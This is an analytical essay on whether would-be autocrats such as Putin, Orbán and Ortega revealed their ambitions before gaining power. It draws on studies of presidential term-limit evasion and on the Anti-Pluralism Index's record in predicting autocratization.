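Four of the ten warned of authoritarian rule, or five if we include Graham. His article describes what the Kremlin had just done to its opponents, but the quoted part does not predict what Putin would do next.

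This is a rough test at best. Schaffner, a student assistant, calls the list "a sampling", and nothing suggests that he drew it at random. Most of the names are prominent Americans who wrote for major newspapers, and he paired their remarks with later ones where he could, which favours people who stayed in public life. Russian journalists and human rights workers, who had seen more of Putin's methods, hardly appear. The quotations are short, and some are about a different question, such as Hill's, which concerned foreign policy and the economy. Even with a random sample of ten, four warnings would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about a sixth to two-thirds. The list also covers only one leader, who did become an autocrat, so a forecaster who distrusted every Russian ruler would score well.

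The warnings were more precise than those about Erdoğan, most of which concerned religion. Safire named the controlled media and the security service, and Pipes expected the government to respect some civil freedoms but repress political expression. Lieven got the direction right but underestimated how far Putin could go. Gorbachev, who saw Putin as a front man for the oligarchs, was wrong about his popularity and about Berezovsky. Nemtsov, who co-wrote one of the friendlier forecasts, later became a leading opponent of Putin, and a gunman shot him dead near the Kremlin in 2015.

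McFaul, who is not on the list, would be hard to classify. In March 2000 he reported that Putin and his aides favoured appointing governors instead of electing them, and that Putin had hinted at a seven-year presidential term. He warned that together these changes could recreate single-party rule. Yet he thought Putin was "too modern and too Western-oriented to believe in dictatorship", and merely indifferent to democracy. That description may have been accurate in 2000, but a president who is indifferent to democracy can still remove checks that get in his way.

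*Russian Presidential Election* (Goldman, 2000), a report to the US Congress that month, noted that some saw Putin as an authoritarian and others as a pragmatic reformer, and that there was evidence for either view. This was a fair assessment given the public record.

### Why Yeltsin's circle chose him

By 1999 Yeltsin was seriously ill, and prosecutors in Russia and Switzerland were investigating his circle's finances. Shevtsova argues that his daughter Tatyana, Yumashev and their associates, whom the press called "the Family", needed a successor who would leave them and their property alone. Putin had no party, following or ideology of his own, so he would owe his position to them. He had also shown his loyalty by standing by Sobchak, a former boss who could no longer do anything for him.

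Members of Yeltsin's circle give other reasons for choosing Putin. Yumashev, Yeltsin's former chief of staff, calls the Family a myth. In BBC's *The man who helped make ex-KGB officer Vladimir Putin a president* (2019), he says he recommended Putin because he was brilliant at his job and had shown himself "a liberal and a democrat" who would continue market reforms. The unnamed insider in Project Syndicate's *The People Versus Putin* also insists that the aim was to continue Yeltsin's reforms, not to protect his family. The banker Sergei Pugachyov told RFE/RL that the circle feared a coup by the security agencies and saw the head of the FSB as protection against one. Yeltsin credited Putin's "soldierly character", according to Jamestown Foundation's *Yeltsin Gives Interviews as His New Book Hits the Stands* (2000).

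The circle's actions in 1999 are more informative than these later accounts, and they suggest that protection was a strong motive, though not the only one. Yevgeny Primakov, prime minister until May 1999, had the support of parliament and was more popular than any other likely presidential candidate. He had also declared war on corruption. Yeltsin fired him, and 81% of Russians disapproved. Shevtsova thinks the Family could not accept an independent man with his own base. His successor, Stepashin, lasted less than three months, partly because the Kremlin was not sure he would protect his benefactors. On the day Putin became acting president, he signed a decree granting Yeltsin immunity from prosecution.

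Yeltsin's circle could also have protected itself by weakening the presidency, so that the next president would be less able to turn on anyone. Under Primakov, Communists and regional leaders had proposed permanently shifting power from the president to parliament and the cabinet. But Yeltsin's people did not want to lose control of the office, and liberal reformers opposed the idea because the left dominated parliament and might block economic reform. They left the presidency very powerful and relied on the character of the man who would hold it.

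### How leaders who look controllable escape control

*How Dictatorships Work*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, uses data from about 200 dictatorships to explain how some leaders gather power at the expense of the colleagues who put them in charge. It treats the relationship as a bargain in which the group needs one person to lead it, and that person promises to consult the others and share the spoils. No court can enforce the promise. The group's only real sanction is to remove the leader, so he keeps his word for as long as he thinks they can and will remove him.

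This gives a ruling group a reason to prefer someone without followers of his own, who should be easy to remove. But once in office, he can build a following by appointing allies and handing out money. He can also take control of the security services, which tell him who is plotting. He can remove members of the group one at a time while rewarding the rest, each of whom may prefer to keep a good position rather than risk it for a rival. Geddes and her colleagues find that leaders concentrate more power when the group was already divided, while a disciplined party or army is better able to hold its leader to the bargain.

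Yeltsin's circle was a loose set of relatives, officials and competing tycoons. For a while it had a strong hold over Putin, because Yeltsin could dismiss a prime minister by decree and had gone through several in a year and a half. Yeltsin gave up that power when he resigned. Removing Putin would then have required an impeachment with two-thirds majorities in both houses of parliament, and by the spring no tycoon except Berezovsky was trying to organise an opposition. Berezovsky was in exile before the end of the year. The circle had judged Putin's personal loyalty correctly, since he left the Yeltsin family in peace, but it had not considered how little that loyalty would protect anyone else.

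Loyalty is also a poor guide when promotion depends on it, because ambitious people will show it too. Suppose a fifth of the candidates for a job secretly want unchecked power, and 90% of those and 60% of the others make a show of devotion to their patron. Then 27% of the candidates who seem devoted are would-be autocrats, so a patron who picks by devotion does slightly worse than one who picks at random, whose chance of choosing a would-be autocrat is 20%.

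### Pinochet, Zia and Hitler

Salvador Allende, Chile's socialist president, made Augusto Pinochet head of the army on 23 August 1973. The outgoing commander, Carlos Prats, had recommended him as a professional soldier who would respect the constitution. Nineteen days later Pinochet led the coup in which Allende died. Pinochet later claimed to have planned it for a long time, but according to most accounts he joined other officers' plot only about two days beforehand. If they are right, he had no plan for Allende to detect when he was appointed. Pinochet's fellow commanders also misjudged him. They expected to rotate the leadership of the junta, but he made himself president in 1974 and four years later expelled the air force commander who had resisted him.

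In 1976 Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, Pakistan's prime minister, promoted Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq to army chief over several more senior generals, expecting this to make Zia dependent on him. Zia was pious and deferential and seemed to have no political following. But command of the army soon ended his dependence on Bhutto, and he overthrew him in July 1977. Zia promised elections within 90 days and did not hold them. Bhutto was hanged in 1979 after a disputed murder trial, and Zia ruled until his death in 1988.

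Hitler's partners had no such excuse, since he had been openly promising to destroy German democracy for years. Franz von Papen, a former chancellor, persuaded President Hindenburg to make Hitler chancellor in January 1933, in a cabinet where conservatives held most of the posts. Papen reportedly boasted that within two months the conservatives would have pushed Hitler into a corner until he squeaked. They counted on Hindenburg's authority and their majority in the cabinet. But the Nazis controlled the Prussian police, and by the end of March an emergency decree and the Enabling Act had made that majority almost irrelevant. Knowing more about Hitler's aims would not have helped Papen, because his mistake was overestimating his own strength.

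Many other leaders who seemed controllable have stayed under control. After the 1964 coup, Brazil's armed forces put five generals in the presidency one after another, and none established lasting personal rule. Putin himself later handed the presidency to Dmitry Medvedev, a loyal subordinate with no power base, and took it back after four years. Unlike Yeltsin, who had retired, Putin stayed on as prime minister and kept the loyalty of the security services, so Medvedev had little chance to break free of him.

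### A plan from the start or a gradual hardening

The political scientist Karen Dawisha argues in *Putin's Kleptocracy* (2014) that Putin and his associates intended to build an authoritarian regime from the beginning. One reason to believe this is that he put the governors and the main television owners under pressure within about ten weeks of his election. The appointment of governors is better evidence. In 2004 Putin abolished their direct election and presented the change as a response to the terrorist attack on a school in Beslan. But McFaul had reported in March 2000 that Putin supported appointing governors, so the attack was at most the occasion for the change.

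Yumashev, by contrast, told an audience in 2019 that he was "100% sure" Putin had expected to serve one term, or two at best (Interfax, 2019). Yumashev is defending his own recommendation, and he could hardly know what Putin thought in private. Putin did talk in 1999 as if he might soon lose his job, telling reporters that he had a few months to crush the Chechen fighters, "and then, they can fire me". This too may have been a pose that the public liked.

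Those who think Putin hardened gradually also point to his economic reforms and his turn towards the West in 2001. Many diplomats who dealt with him then thought he was sincere, and perhaps he was. But this is weak evidence for their view, because a leader can be pro-Western and favour free markets while crushing his opponents, as Pinochet did. Brzezinski's article of January 2000 mentions people who hoped that Putin would become Russia's Pinochet.

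Before the election, Putin probably already wanted a presidency that governors, television owners and tycoons could not defy. He announced part of this aim, his advisers discussed more of it, and he acted on it as soon as he could. He hid chiefly the harm it would do to the press. Nothing known from 1999 or 2000 shows that he also aimed to stay in power indefinitely. Shevtsova, who had watched him closely through his first years as president, still called his Russia an unfinished story. His wish to stay may have grown as the people who could have made him leave lost their power, or he may have kept it to himself from the start, and the early record is not enough to tell which.

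## Ambition that forms in office

A president may take office intending to serve two terms and leave, then decide in the seventh year to stay for good. Even a complete set of diaries, private letters and recorded phone calls from the first campaign would show no trace of this plan, because the president had not yet formed it. The formal models of concealment leave out this case because they fix a leader's type before the first move. But years in power can change what politicians stand to lose and what they can get away with, and either change may alter what they want.

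### Reasons to stay that did not exist before

Near the end of a term, a leader has to compare leaving with trying to stay. Trying is the better choice if

p × S + (1 − p) × F > L

Here p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, S is the value of staying, F is the value of a failed attempt and L is the value of leaving on time. In an invented example, S is 10, F is −20 and L, a comfortable retirement, is 8. If p is 80%, trying to stay is worth 4, so the leader leaves. If prosecutors then open a file on his family and L drops to −10, he tries to stay, even though he values power no more than before. A better chance of success can have the same effect. If L is still 8 but the opposition has collapsed and p is 95%, trying is worth 8.5, which is more than leaving.

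In *Understanding and Responding to Global Democratic Backsliding* (2022), Carothers and Press attribute several leaders' turn against democracy to what they risked by leaving office. Patrice Talon, a cotton magnate who became president of Benin in 2016, had spent 2012 to 2015 in exile, so he knew that losing power could threaten his fortune and his freedom. Bidzina Ivanishvili, the billionaire who in practice leads Georgia's ruling party, has seen the former president Mikheil Saakashvili go to prison.

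Leaders often create part of the danger they face on leaving office. Someone who takes bribes in the second year needs a friendly prosecutor by the fourth, and appointing one gives the next government another charge to bring. A leader can take many such steps without ever having planned to rule indefinitely. Prosecuting former presidents may also give their successors a reason to stay in power. According to the Spanish summary of McKie's working paper *Comparative Continuismo*, presidents are more likely to abolish term limits altogether where recent predecessors faced prosecution after leaving office. But never prosecuting former presidents signals to later ones that corruption will go unpunished.

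Opportunity has better statistical support. McKie finds that the best predictor of whether presidents get around their term limits is how competitive elections have been over time. Presidents abolish the limits where elections are least competitive and do not try where they are most competitive. Carothers and Hartnett (2024), in *Misunderstanding Democratic Backsliding*, similarly argue that democracies backslide less because they fail to deliver than because they fail to constrain the "predatory political ambitions" of certain elected leaders. In an ECPS interview, *When Institutions Fail, Protest Becomes the Last Line of Democratic Defense*, Carothers also names elite opportunism and permissive institutions as central causes. None of this shows that opportunity creates the wish to stay in office. It may only let leaders act on a wish they already had, as the phrase "predatory political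 ambitions" seems to imply.

A leader can end up surrounded by people who agree with him without purging anyone. Suppose nine ministers are willing to object to a bad plan, each has a one-in-three chance of losing the post each year, and every replacement agrees with the leader. On average, six objectors remain after one year, four after two and about one after five. The leader hears less criticism over time and may conclude that his plans have improved. This is plausible, but most of the evidence comes from self-serving later accounts. Party colleagues do sometimes object effectively. The African National Congress forced Jacob Zuma out of South Africa's presidency in 2018, and leaders of Rafael Correa's party in Ecuador encouraged him not to run again because they worried that he would lead them to defeat.

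Some leaders also come to believe, or say they believe, that the country cannot do without them. Carothers and Press cite John Magufuli of Tanzania and Aleksandar Vučić of Serbia, and concede that it is hard to tell belief from excuse. Both men made the claim mainly about their parties. Magufuli modelled himself on Julius Nyerere, the country's founding president, who also thought the party was essential to Tanzania but stepped down voluntarily in 1985. A leader who thinks his party is indispensable can therefore still leave office, though he probably won't let the opposition win. Magufuli died in 2021, early in his second term, so nobody knows whether he would have respected the term limit.

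### Leaders who won by conventional appeals

Carothers and Press looked for countries that at least two major democracy indices had rated as electoral democracies or better at some point since 2005, and whose democracies had then declined significantly. They removed countries that had already recovered, such as Ecuador and Zambia, which left 27. Many popular explanations fit these cases poorly. Russian or Chinese influence hardly mattered in India or Benin, for example, and Poland and the Philippines had strong economic growth before their democracies declined. Carothers and Press therefore sort the cases by what motivated the people responsible.

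| Type | Appeal before taking power | What drives the attack on democracy | Examples among the 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grievance-fuelled illiberalism | A grievance blamed on the existing system | The claim that democratic rules stand in the way of redress | Hungary, Turkey, India, Brazil, the Philippines, the United States |
| Opportunistic authoritarianism | Conventional policies, sometimes more democracy | The leader's own survival and protection | Benin, Georgia, Tanzania, Nicaragua, Serbia |
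| Entrenched-interest revanchism | Usually none, since the army takes power by force | Recovering power lost in a transition to democracy | Egypt, Myanmar, Sudan |

The three types have six, five and three examples, but Carothers and Press chose the examples to illustrate the types, so these numbers do not show how common each type is.

Opportunistic authoritarians, the second type, are the most likely to have had no early ambition to seize power. They campaign on ordinary issues, win by the rules, and then decide that losing power would be too dangerous. Carothers and Press think they are more common where institutions are very weak, because a leader there can push the courts and parliament aside without a popular cause to justify it. This fits the idea that opportunity matters. But a leader who had planned to seize power from the start would also have campaigned on ordinary issues, and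 Carothers and Press classified the leaders already knowing how they later behaved.

Talon's record shows how hard it is to tell a late aim from a hidden one. He campaigned in 2016 on limiting presidents to a single term, and the following year parliament narrowly refused to consider his proposal. He then ran again in 2021, after new rules and court cases had kept his main rivals out. If he had secretly planned to hold on to power, he would probably not have proposed a limit on himself, unless he expected parliament to refuse. He also did not stand for a third term in 2026, when the parties that supported him ran his finance minister. He had packed the courts and prosecuted his opponents, so he clearly wanted protection from them, but the evidence that he wanted to remain president for as long as possible is much weaker.

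### Ortega in 1990 and 2007

Daniel Ortega of Nicaragua seems at first a clear example of the opportunistic type. He returned to the presidency in January 2007 as a moderate. He had campaigned on reconciliation, chosen a former opponent from the civil war as his running mate and made peace with the Catholic Church. Carothers and Press note that the mass protests of 2018 threatened his family's business empire, and that some analysts see this threat as a key reason he crushed the protests and had every serious challenger arrested before the 2021 election.

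The dates fit only part of this account. In 2009 Sandinista judges on the Supreme Court set aside the ban on consecutive re-election, and in 2014 Ortega's majority in parliament abolished presidential term limits. Fear of losing everything may explain the violence of 2018, but not why he had removed the legal obstacles to staying in office four years before the protests.

Daniel Ortega's Sandinista movement took power by force in 1979. He won the presidency in 1984, in an election that part of the opposition boycotted. He governed during a civil war, and his government censored newspapers and closed one for more than a year. In February 1990 he lost to Violeta Chamorro by 55% to 41% and handed over power. That was better evidence that he was willing to leave office than any promise he made in 2006.

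But Ortega left on unusually favorable terms. The flyingpenguin blog post *How often do authoritarian regimes willingly and peacefully give up power?* notes that his brother Humberto commanded the army until 1995 and that Ortega promised to go on "governing from below". Departing Sandinistas had also taken state property for themselves in what Nicaraguans call the *piñata*. L in the inequality above was therefore fairly high in 1990, so his departure is weak evidence of what he would do when leaving meant losing the army's protection and the family's wealth.

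In opposition, Ortega then made a pact with President Arnoldo Alemán. Their parties divided seats on the Supreme Court and the electoral council between them and lowered the share of the vote needed to win the presidency in one round. Ortega won in 2006 with 38%, which would not have been enough under the old rule. Before he returned to power, Nicaraguans could therefore see that he was willing to bend courts and electoral rules to regain it.

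Ortega is a poor example of a leader whose ambition left no early record. His aims may well have changed between 1990 and 2007, perhaps because he had lost three elections in a row, but by 2007 voters had considerable evidence by which to judge him, as Venezuelans had with Chávez in 1998.

### How often presidents try to outstay their terms

Term limits make it possible to count the presidents who wanted more time in office, because by a known date each president must either leave or try to get around the limit. In Gultasli's interview *Prof. Corrales*, the political scientist Javier Corrales says this fixed end date is probably the strongest check on a president.

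*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, by the legal scholar Mila Versteeg and her co-authors, follows 234 incumbents in 106 countries from 2000. About a third of those who reached their term limit tried to stay in office. Outside the world's strongest democracies, the share was about half. Roughly two-thirds of the attempts succeeded, so about two in nine of all the presidents who reached their limit stayed past it.

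None of them simply ignored the constitution. Two-thirds of the attempts involved amending it, and 40% of those failed. Others used methods that drew less attention:

- A president adopts a new constitution and argues that earlier terms no longer count. This worked every time.
- Courts interpret the limit away. This failed only once.
- The president postpones the election, citing instability. About two-thirds of these attempts succeeded.
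- The president installs a successor he expects to control, as Putin did with Medvedev. Two-thirds of those who tried this failed.

Courts helped in 30% of the successful attempts to evade term limits. Only Colombia's constitutional court stopped an attempt, by refusing Álvaro Uribe a third term. Widespread popular resistance was the usual reason attempts failed. A constitutional amendment has to go through parliament or a referendum in public, which gives opponents something to mobilise against.

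McKie counts 207 presidents in Latin America, Africa, the Middle East and Asia who reached the end of their terms after their countries had adopted or readopted term limits. Of these, 30% tried to get around the limits. Because McKie left out the rich democracies, this rate is better compared with Versteeg and colleagues' figure of about half than with their global figure of a third. The studies also cover different periods, and Versteeg and colleagues include countries that were hardly democratic, such as Rwanda. They count postponing elections and choosing obedient successors as attempts, which raises their rate, whereas McKie concentrates on changes to the rules on tenure.

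Both studies show that presidents often want more time in office. They cannot show when the wish began, because they observe it at the end of the last permitted term, often eight or ten years after the first campaign. Suppose a third of all presidents try to stay, including everyone who arrived with a plan to do so. If one president in ten arrived with such a plan, 70% of the attempts come from presidents who had no plan at the start. If three in ten did, that share falls to 10%, even though the rate of attempts is the same.

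The rate also doesn't count every president who wants to stay. McKie finds that elections are most competitive where presidents don't try to stay, less competitive where they try and fail, and least competitive where they succeed. Presidents therefore seem to judge their chances reasonably well, and some of those who step down on time would presumably have stayed if they could. Others leave because they can get what they want in another way. Andrés Manuel López Obrador considered ending Mexico's term limit and, in Corrales's view, was popular enough to try, but he stepped down in 2024. Corrales and Stokes (2026), in *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit*, think that having a chosen ally succeed him persuaded him to go.

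Wanting more time in office also differs from wanting power without checks. Some of the presidents in McKie's study obtained only one extra term, and a popular leader may seek another term to finish a programme.

### When Orbán's aim became readable

Viktor Orbán never faced a term limit, since Hungary sets none for prime ministers. In 1988 he helped found Fidesz, a liberal party for young people, and in June 1989 he told a crowd in Budapest that Hungary needed free elections and the withdrawal of Soviet troops. After Fidesz did badly in the 1994 election, Orbán moved into the gap left by the main conservative party, which was falling apart. By 1998 he led the Hungarian right and was prime minister at 35.

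Critics had reason to worry about Viktor Orbán's first government, because parliament met in full session only every third week and the supervisory boards of public broadcasting operated without members nominated by the opposition. But the courts stayed independent, and he left office after narrowly losing the 2002 election. He told supporters afterwards that "the homeland cannot be in opposition". Many opponents took this to mean that only his side could legitimately govern, though he may also have been trying to cheer up a defeated crowd.

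Gábor Fodor, who co-founded Fidesz with Orbán and roomed with him as a student, has said that Orbán was domineering and intolerant even as a young man. Fodor left Fidesz for a rival party in 1993, and his description became well known after Orbán had proved him right. The description is also of Orbán's temperament, and many domineering people accept losing elections.

Orbán's first government and his departure in 2002 are not strong evidence of what he wanted, because he lacked the two-thirds of parliament needed to change the constitution. His Socialist and liberal predecessors held 72% of the seats from 1994 to 1998 and used their majority to require four-fifths of members to agree on the rules for drafting a new constitution. They had the same opportunity that Orbán later had and did not take it. This may be partly because each of the two parties could block the other, but the comparison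 still suggests that opportunity alone does not explain what Fidesz did.

Orbán lost again in 2006. That autumn a recording leaked in which the Socialist prime minister, Ferenc Gyurcsány, admitted to his party that they had lied to win, and the government never recovered. In September 2009, with victory nearly certain, Orbán spoke to an invited audience of sympathetic intellectuals in the village of Kötcse. He said that Hungarian politics no longer had to be a contest between two evenly matched camps, and that for the next 15 to 20 years one large governing party could form a "central political force field" and represent the national interest without constant argument over values.

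A newspaper published Orbán's speech in February 2010, two months before the election, so voters could have read it. The speech can be read as a plan to make defeat impossible, or as an ordinary ambition to keep winning against a discredited opposition, as Sweden's Social Democrats did for decades without harming democracy. Orbán did not say what he would do to the courts, the press or the electoral law. But a politician who regards argument between rival parties as a problem to overcome has less reason to protect the institutions that let rivals compete, so the speech should have made an attentive reader more worried.

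In April 2010 Fidesz won 53% of the party-list vote and 68% of the seats. It had not campaigned on a new constitution, but in May it announced a new political, economic and social system with "new rules in every area of life" (its programme, quoted by Carothers and Press). That summer it repealed the four-fifths safeguard. By the end of 2011 it had narrowed the Constitutional Court's powers, put its own appointees in charge of media regulation for nine years, passed a constitution without opposition votes and redrawn the electoral districts.

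Observers could therefore see his wish for lasting dominance by February 2010 and, from that summer, his willingness to remove checks to secure it. The record before 2009 fits a politician who changed after losing twice at least as well as it fits one who was waiting for a large enough majority. Notes of his private conversations between 2002 and 2009 might show which he was.

### How such leaders lose office

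In April 2026, after sixteen years in power, Orbán lost an election and conceded. Corrales and Stokes show that his defeat was fairly typical, though it surprised many people. They identify 27 instances of democratic erosion in 22 countries since 1999. In twenty, the leader left office before completing a transition to authoritarian rule. Six of these leaders lost re-election and term limits stopped another six. The other eight left for other reasons, such as pressure from their own party or mass protest. Impeachment rarely worked. Only Ortega's Nicaragua and Chávez's Venezuela became consolidated authoritarian systems, and the other five instances are undecided.

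This is more hopeful than Laebens's data, in which six of the 22 attempts with a known outcome ended in lasting control. The two studies use different lists and tests of success. Orbán, for example, dominated Hungary for many years without turning it into a full autocracy.

Fifteen of the twenty leaders who left had successors who stopped or reversed the erosion. On average, though, the leaders had spent nine years in office, long enough to fill courts and agencies with people who stay after the leader goes. Some leaders also return to office. Orbán came back eight years after his first defeat, Ortega seventeen years after his, and Donald Trump, whose 2020 loss is among the six, returned to the White House in 2025.

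Leaving office is also ambiguous evidence about a leader's ambition. Carothers and Press ask whether strong institutions stopped Edgar Lungu, the Zambian president who lost in 2021 and eventually accepted the result, from entrenching himself, or whether he was never determined enough to do so. The same question applies to Orbán. His concession counts against the belief that he would never leave. But he had spent sixteen years making his defeat less likely, and he governed for almost exactly as long as he had hoped at Kötcse.

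## How often ambition was visible before power was won

The most systematic evidence on how often observers could recognise a future autocrat in advance comes from Medzihorsky and Lindberg's Anti-Pluralism Index, which builds on a test that the political scientist Juan Linz proposed in 1978. The careers of Erdoğan, Chávez, Putin and Orbán cannot show how often this was possible, because these leaders are famous for what they did with power.

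### Linz's test

Linz studied how democracies collapse, and drew heavily on Europe between the wars. He wanted to identify politicians who were disloyal to democracy or only "semi-loyal" to it. His test has four warning signs, in the summary that Medzihorsky and Lindberg give:

- The party will not publicly commit itself to legal means of gaining power.
- It does not reject the use of force, or is willing to call on the army.
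- It denies that its democratic rivals have a legitimate place in politics.
- It is ready to curtail the civil liberties of their leaders and supporters.

In *How Democracies Die*, Levitsky and Ziblatt list four warning signs that voters could look for in a politician's behaviour. The politician might call rivals criminals or foreign agents, keep ties to militias, refuse to accept an election as legitimate, or threaten critics with legal action. Levitsky and Ziblatt consider even one sign a cause for concern, but they concede that some future autocrats show none of these signs. Their example is Orbán, who in their view governed democratically in his first term and whose authoritarian turn after 2010 came as a surprise.

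Linz himself expected the signs to fade as a party grew. He found that parties hostile to democracy are usually open about it while they have little influence. Once they appeal to a wider public, they send "equivocal messages" that keep their radical followers while claiming to seek power legally (quoted in a 2021 working paper by Medzihorsky, Lindberg and Anna Lührmann). If he was right, the test works worst just before a party wins, when voters most need it.

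### From expert answers to a score

The ratings come from V-Party, a dataset in which 665 country experts assessed parties that won more than 5% of the vote in a legislative election between 1970 and 2019. The experts chose among five answers to each of four questions. Usually four or more experts answered each question, though at least a tenth of the ratings come from two or fewer.

| What the experts judged | Best answer | Worst answer | Weight |
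|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' commitment to free elections and to freedom of speech, media, assembly and association | Fully committed | Not at all committed | 2 |
| Leaders' attitude to violence against domestic opponents | Consistently reject it | Often encourage it | 1 |
| Whether the majority's will should prevail even if it violates minority rights | Never | Always | 1 |
| Severe personal attacks on opponents, or demonization of them | Never | Always | 0.5 |

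A statistical model corrects for experts who use the scale more harshly or more mildly than others. It places each party on a continuous scale for each question, on which higher numbers are more democratic and zero is roughly average. The index then combines the four:

API = 1 − Φ((2C + V + M + 0.5D) / 4.5)

C is the score for commitment to the democratic process, V for rejecting violence, M for respecting minority rights and D for treating opponents decently. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. A party that scores zero on all four gets 0.50, a party one unit better on all four gets 0.16, and a party one unit worse on all four gets 0.84.

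The weights reflect a judgement that rejecting elections is much worse than using harsh language, which may only be a sign of a rough political culture. A party that scores 1 on three of the questions and −2 on its treatment of opponents has an index of only 0.25. If its one low score is instead −1 on commitment to democracy, the index is 0.46, which is enough for Medzihorsky and Lindberg to class it as anti-pluralist.

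Averaging the scores departs from the rule that one bad sign is enough. On a scale where 1 is worst, Britain's Conservatives in 2019 scored 0.87 for demonizing opponents and the US Republicans in 2016 scored 0.86. The Conservatives did worse on minority rights. But the Republicans did worse on lack of commitment to democracy (0.28 against 0.09) and encouraging violence (0.36 against 0.04). Their candidate, Donald Trump, had offered to pay the legal fees of supporters who hit protesters. The overall scores were 0.35 for the Conservatives and 0.69 for the Republicans, on opposite sides of the cut-off.

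The Medzihorsky and Lindberg working paper puts the 0.43 cut-off at about the 75th percentile of governing parties in the democracies studied. It therefore flags the worst-scoring quarter of those parties, whatever their actual risk.

### What happened after 771 elections

Medzihorsky and Lindberg studied 771 elections in 104 countries. Their table sorts the winning parties by rating and by whether the country was autocratizing the following year.

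| Winning party | No autocratization the next year | Autocratization the next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralist | 542 (94%) | 36 (6%) | 578 |
| Anti-pluralist | 137 (71%) | 56 (29%) | 193 |
| All | 679 (88%) | 92 (12%) | 771 |

(The Medzihorsky and Lindberg working paper prints 46 where the published article has 56. The totals add up only with 56.)

Autocratization was thus nearly five times as common after an anti-pluralist party won. The columns show that the index flagged 61% of the winners whose countries were autocratizing a year later and raised a false alarm for 20% of the other winners, which gives the likelihood ratio of about 3 for a bad rating. The ratio for a good rating is the 39% it missed divided by the 80% it correctly cleared, or about 0.5, so a pluralist rating roughly halves the odds of autocratization and lowers the risk from 12% to 6%. This is some reassurance,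 but the main reason to feel safe about a pluralist winner is that autocratization is uncommon in the year after any party wins.

The false-alarm rate depends partly on the cut-off. The index flagged 193 parties, but there were only 92 cases to find, so even a perfect index would have raised 101 false alarms, a rate of 15%. Flagging a quarter of the winners at random would have produced a false-alarm rate of 25% and caught 25% of the cases. The index is therefore about midway between chance and perfection, both at catching cases and at avoiding false alarms.

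Among the anti-pluralist winners, the median score was 0.77 where autocratization followed and 0.68 where it did not. Raising the cut-off to 0.77 would therefore bring the false-alarm rate below 10%, but it would also reduce the share of the 92 cases caught to about 30%.

Medzihorsky and Lindberg also report the area under the curve (AUC), a measure that doesn't depend on a cut-off. They randomly drew 10,000 pairs of elections, each with one election that led to autocratization and one that did not. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the model predicts a higher risk for the election that led to autocratization. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. The index achieves 0.79. They refitted the model without each pair before predicting it, so the model was tested only on elections that had not been used to fit it.

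An AUC of 0.79 means that, given one election that ended badly and one that didn't, the index scores the bad one higher about 79% of the time. Voters, however, face a single candidate who will most likely turn out to be harmless, and 71% of the winners the index flags are false alarms.

### Which signs were informative

The two most useful of the four questions cover lack of commitment to the democratic process and acceptance of violence. Each reaches an AUC of 0.77 alone, almost as high as the full index. Demonizing opponents reaches 0.73 and disrespect for minority rights 0.72. When Medzihorsky and Lindberg put all four into one model, commitment and violence remain the most informative, though extreme demonization is also a warning sign.

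Populism is a weaker sign than its reputation suggests. Medzihorsky and Lindberg's measure of it, which combines hostility to elites with praise of ordinary people, reaches 0.66. A party's position on the economic left-right scale reaches 0.62, and its cultural conservatism 0.61. A voter who avoided populists or parties far from the centre would have done noticeably worse than one who asked whether a party's leaders accepted losing elections and rejected violence.

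The country's circumstances matter about as much as the party. Medzihorsky and Lindberg add conditions from the year before the election, such as the strength of the courts and parliament, income, economic growth, inequality and the state of democracy in the region, but this raises the AUC of the index only from 0.79 to 0.83. A model that replaces the index with the party's economic position also reaches 0.83, so nearly all of that model's predictive power must come from the conditions. Anti-pluralism remains associated with autocratization after adjusting for these conditions, so it is more than a by-product of weak institutions. But observers who already know that a country has weak courts and a struggling economy may learn only a little more from the party's rating.

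### Where familiar parties fall

Chávez's party in 1998 and Jair Bolsonaro's in 2018, when he won Brazil's presidency, are easy cases, since both scored 0.95. The AKP and Fidesz, by contrast, were first rated on the pluralist side of the line. The AKP's rating then worsened at every election and reached the maximum of 1.0 in 2018.

Poland's Law and Justice party also started out pluralist. It scored 0.23 in 2005, when it first gained power, and 0.71 when it returned in 2015 after eight years in opposition. Polish voters could see the change before they gave the party power again. In Turkey, by contrast, the AKP's ratings worsened while it was already governing.

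Law and Justice's score of 0.71 is nearly the same as the 0.72 of Silvio Berlusconi's party in 2001. Poland's electoral democracy score fell from 0.89 in 2014 to 0.69 in 2019, while Italy's institutions held. Stronger checks on power may explain some of the false alarms. The Medzihorsky and Lindberg working paper gives a median of 0.73 on a 0-to-1 index of legal, judicial and parliamentary constraints for countries where democracy survived an anti-pluralist win, and 0.66 for those that autocratized. Some leaders counted as false alarms may therefore have had the ambitions their party's score suggested but been unable to act on them.

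The 36 misses are also a mixed group. Bulgaria's GERB party scored a mild 0.13 when it gained power in 2009, then put loyalists in charge of media outlets, anti-corruption agencies and the council that oversees the judiciary. The index is supposed to catch parties like GERB, but its leaders gave little warning. Other misses may not be errors. In Brazil, Congress removed the elected president, Dilma Rousseff, in 2016 under circumstances that Medzihorsky and Lindberg call dubious. If others caused the decline, her party's pluralist rating was not a mistake. The misses also include small declines in Hungary in 2007 and the United States in 2015, before the parties responsible for the larger declines had taken office. Removing cases like these would raise the detection rate somewhat, to 65% if, say, the winner did not cause six of the 36 declines.

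### How far to trust the rates

The early ratings of the AKP and Fidesz are the best evidence that hindsight did not shape the scores, because experts who read later events into their ratings would have rated both parties harshly from the start. But a smaller bias could still matter in borderline cases. Suppose hindsight pushed ten of the 56 correctly flagged parties over the cut-off and kept ten well-behaved ones below it. The true detection rate would then be 50% and the false-alarm rate 22%, which would lower the likelihood ratio from 3.0 to 2.3.

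A bigger problem for anyone assessing a newcomer is that the table includes re-elected governments, which the experts could judge by their record in office. The AKP's rating of 1.0 in 2018 reflects, among other things, that its government had jailed opponents and controlled access to national television. The outcome also overlaps with the rating, because the table counts a country that is autocratizing the year after the vote even if the decline began years before the vote. In such cases the index describes a decline that is already visible. The table can also count the same long decline again at each election.

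In a supplement to the article, Medzihorsky and Lindberg re-ran their regressions on new incumbents only, but the table doesn't separate new incumbents from re-elected parties, so the rates of 61% and 20% apply to both groups combined. As an invented example, if half of the 92 cases involved re-elected parties and the index flagged 35 of those 46, an overall rate of 61% would mean that it flagged only 21 of the 46 newcomers, or 46%. If the false-alarm rate for newcomers were 20%, their likelihood ratio would be 2.3.

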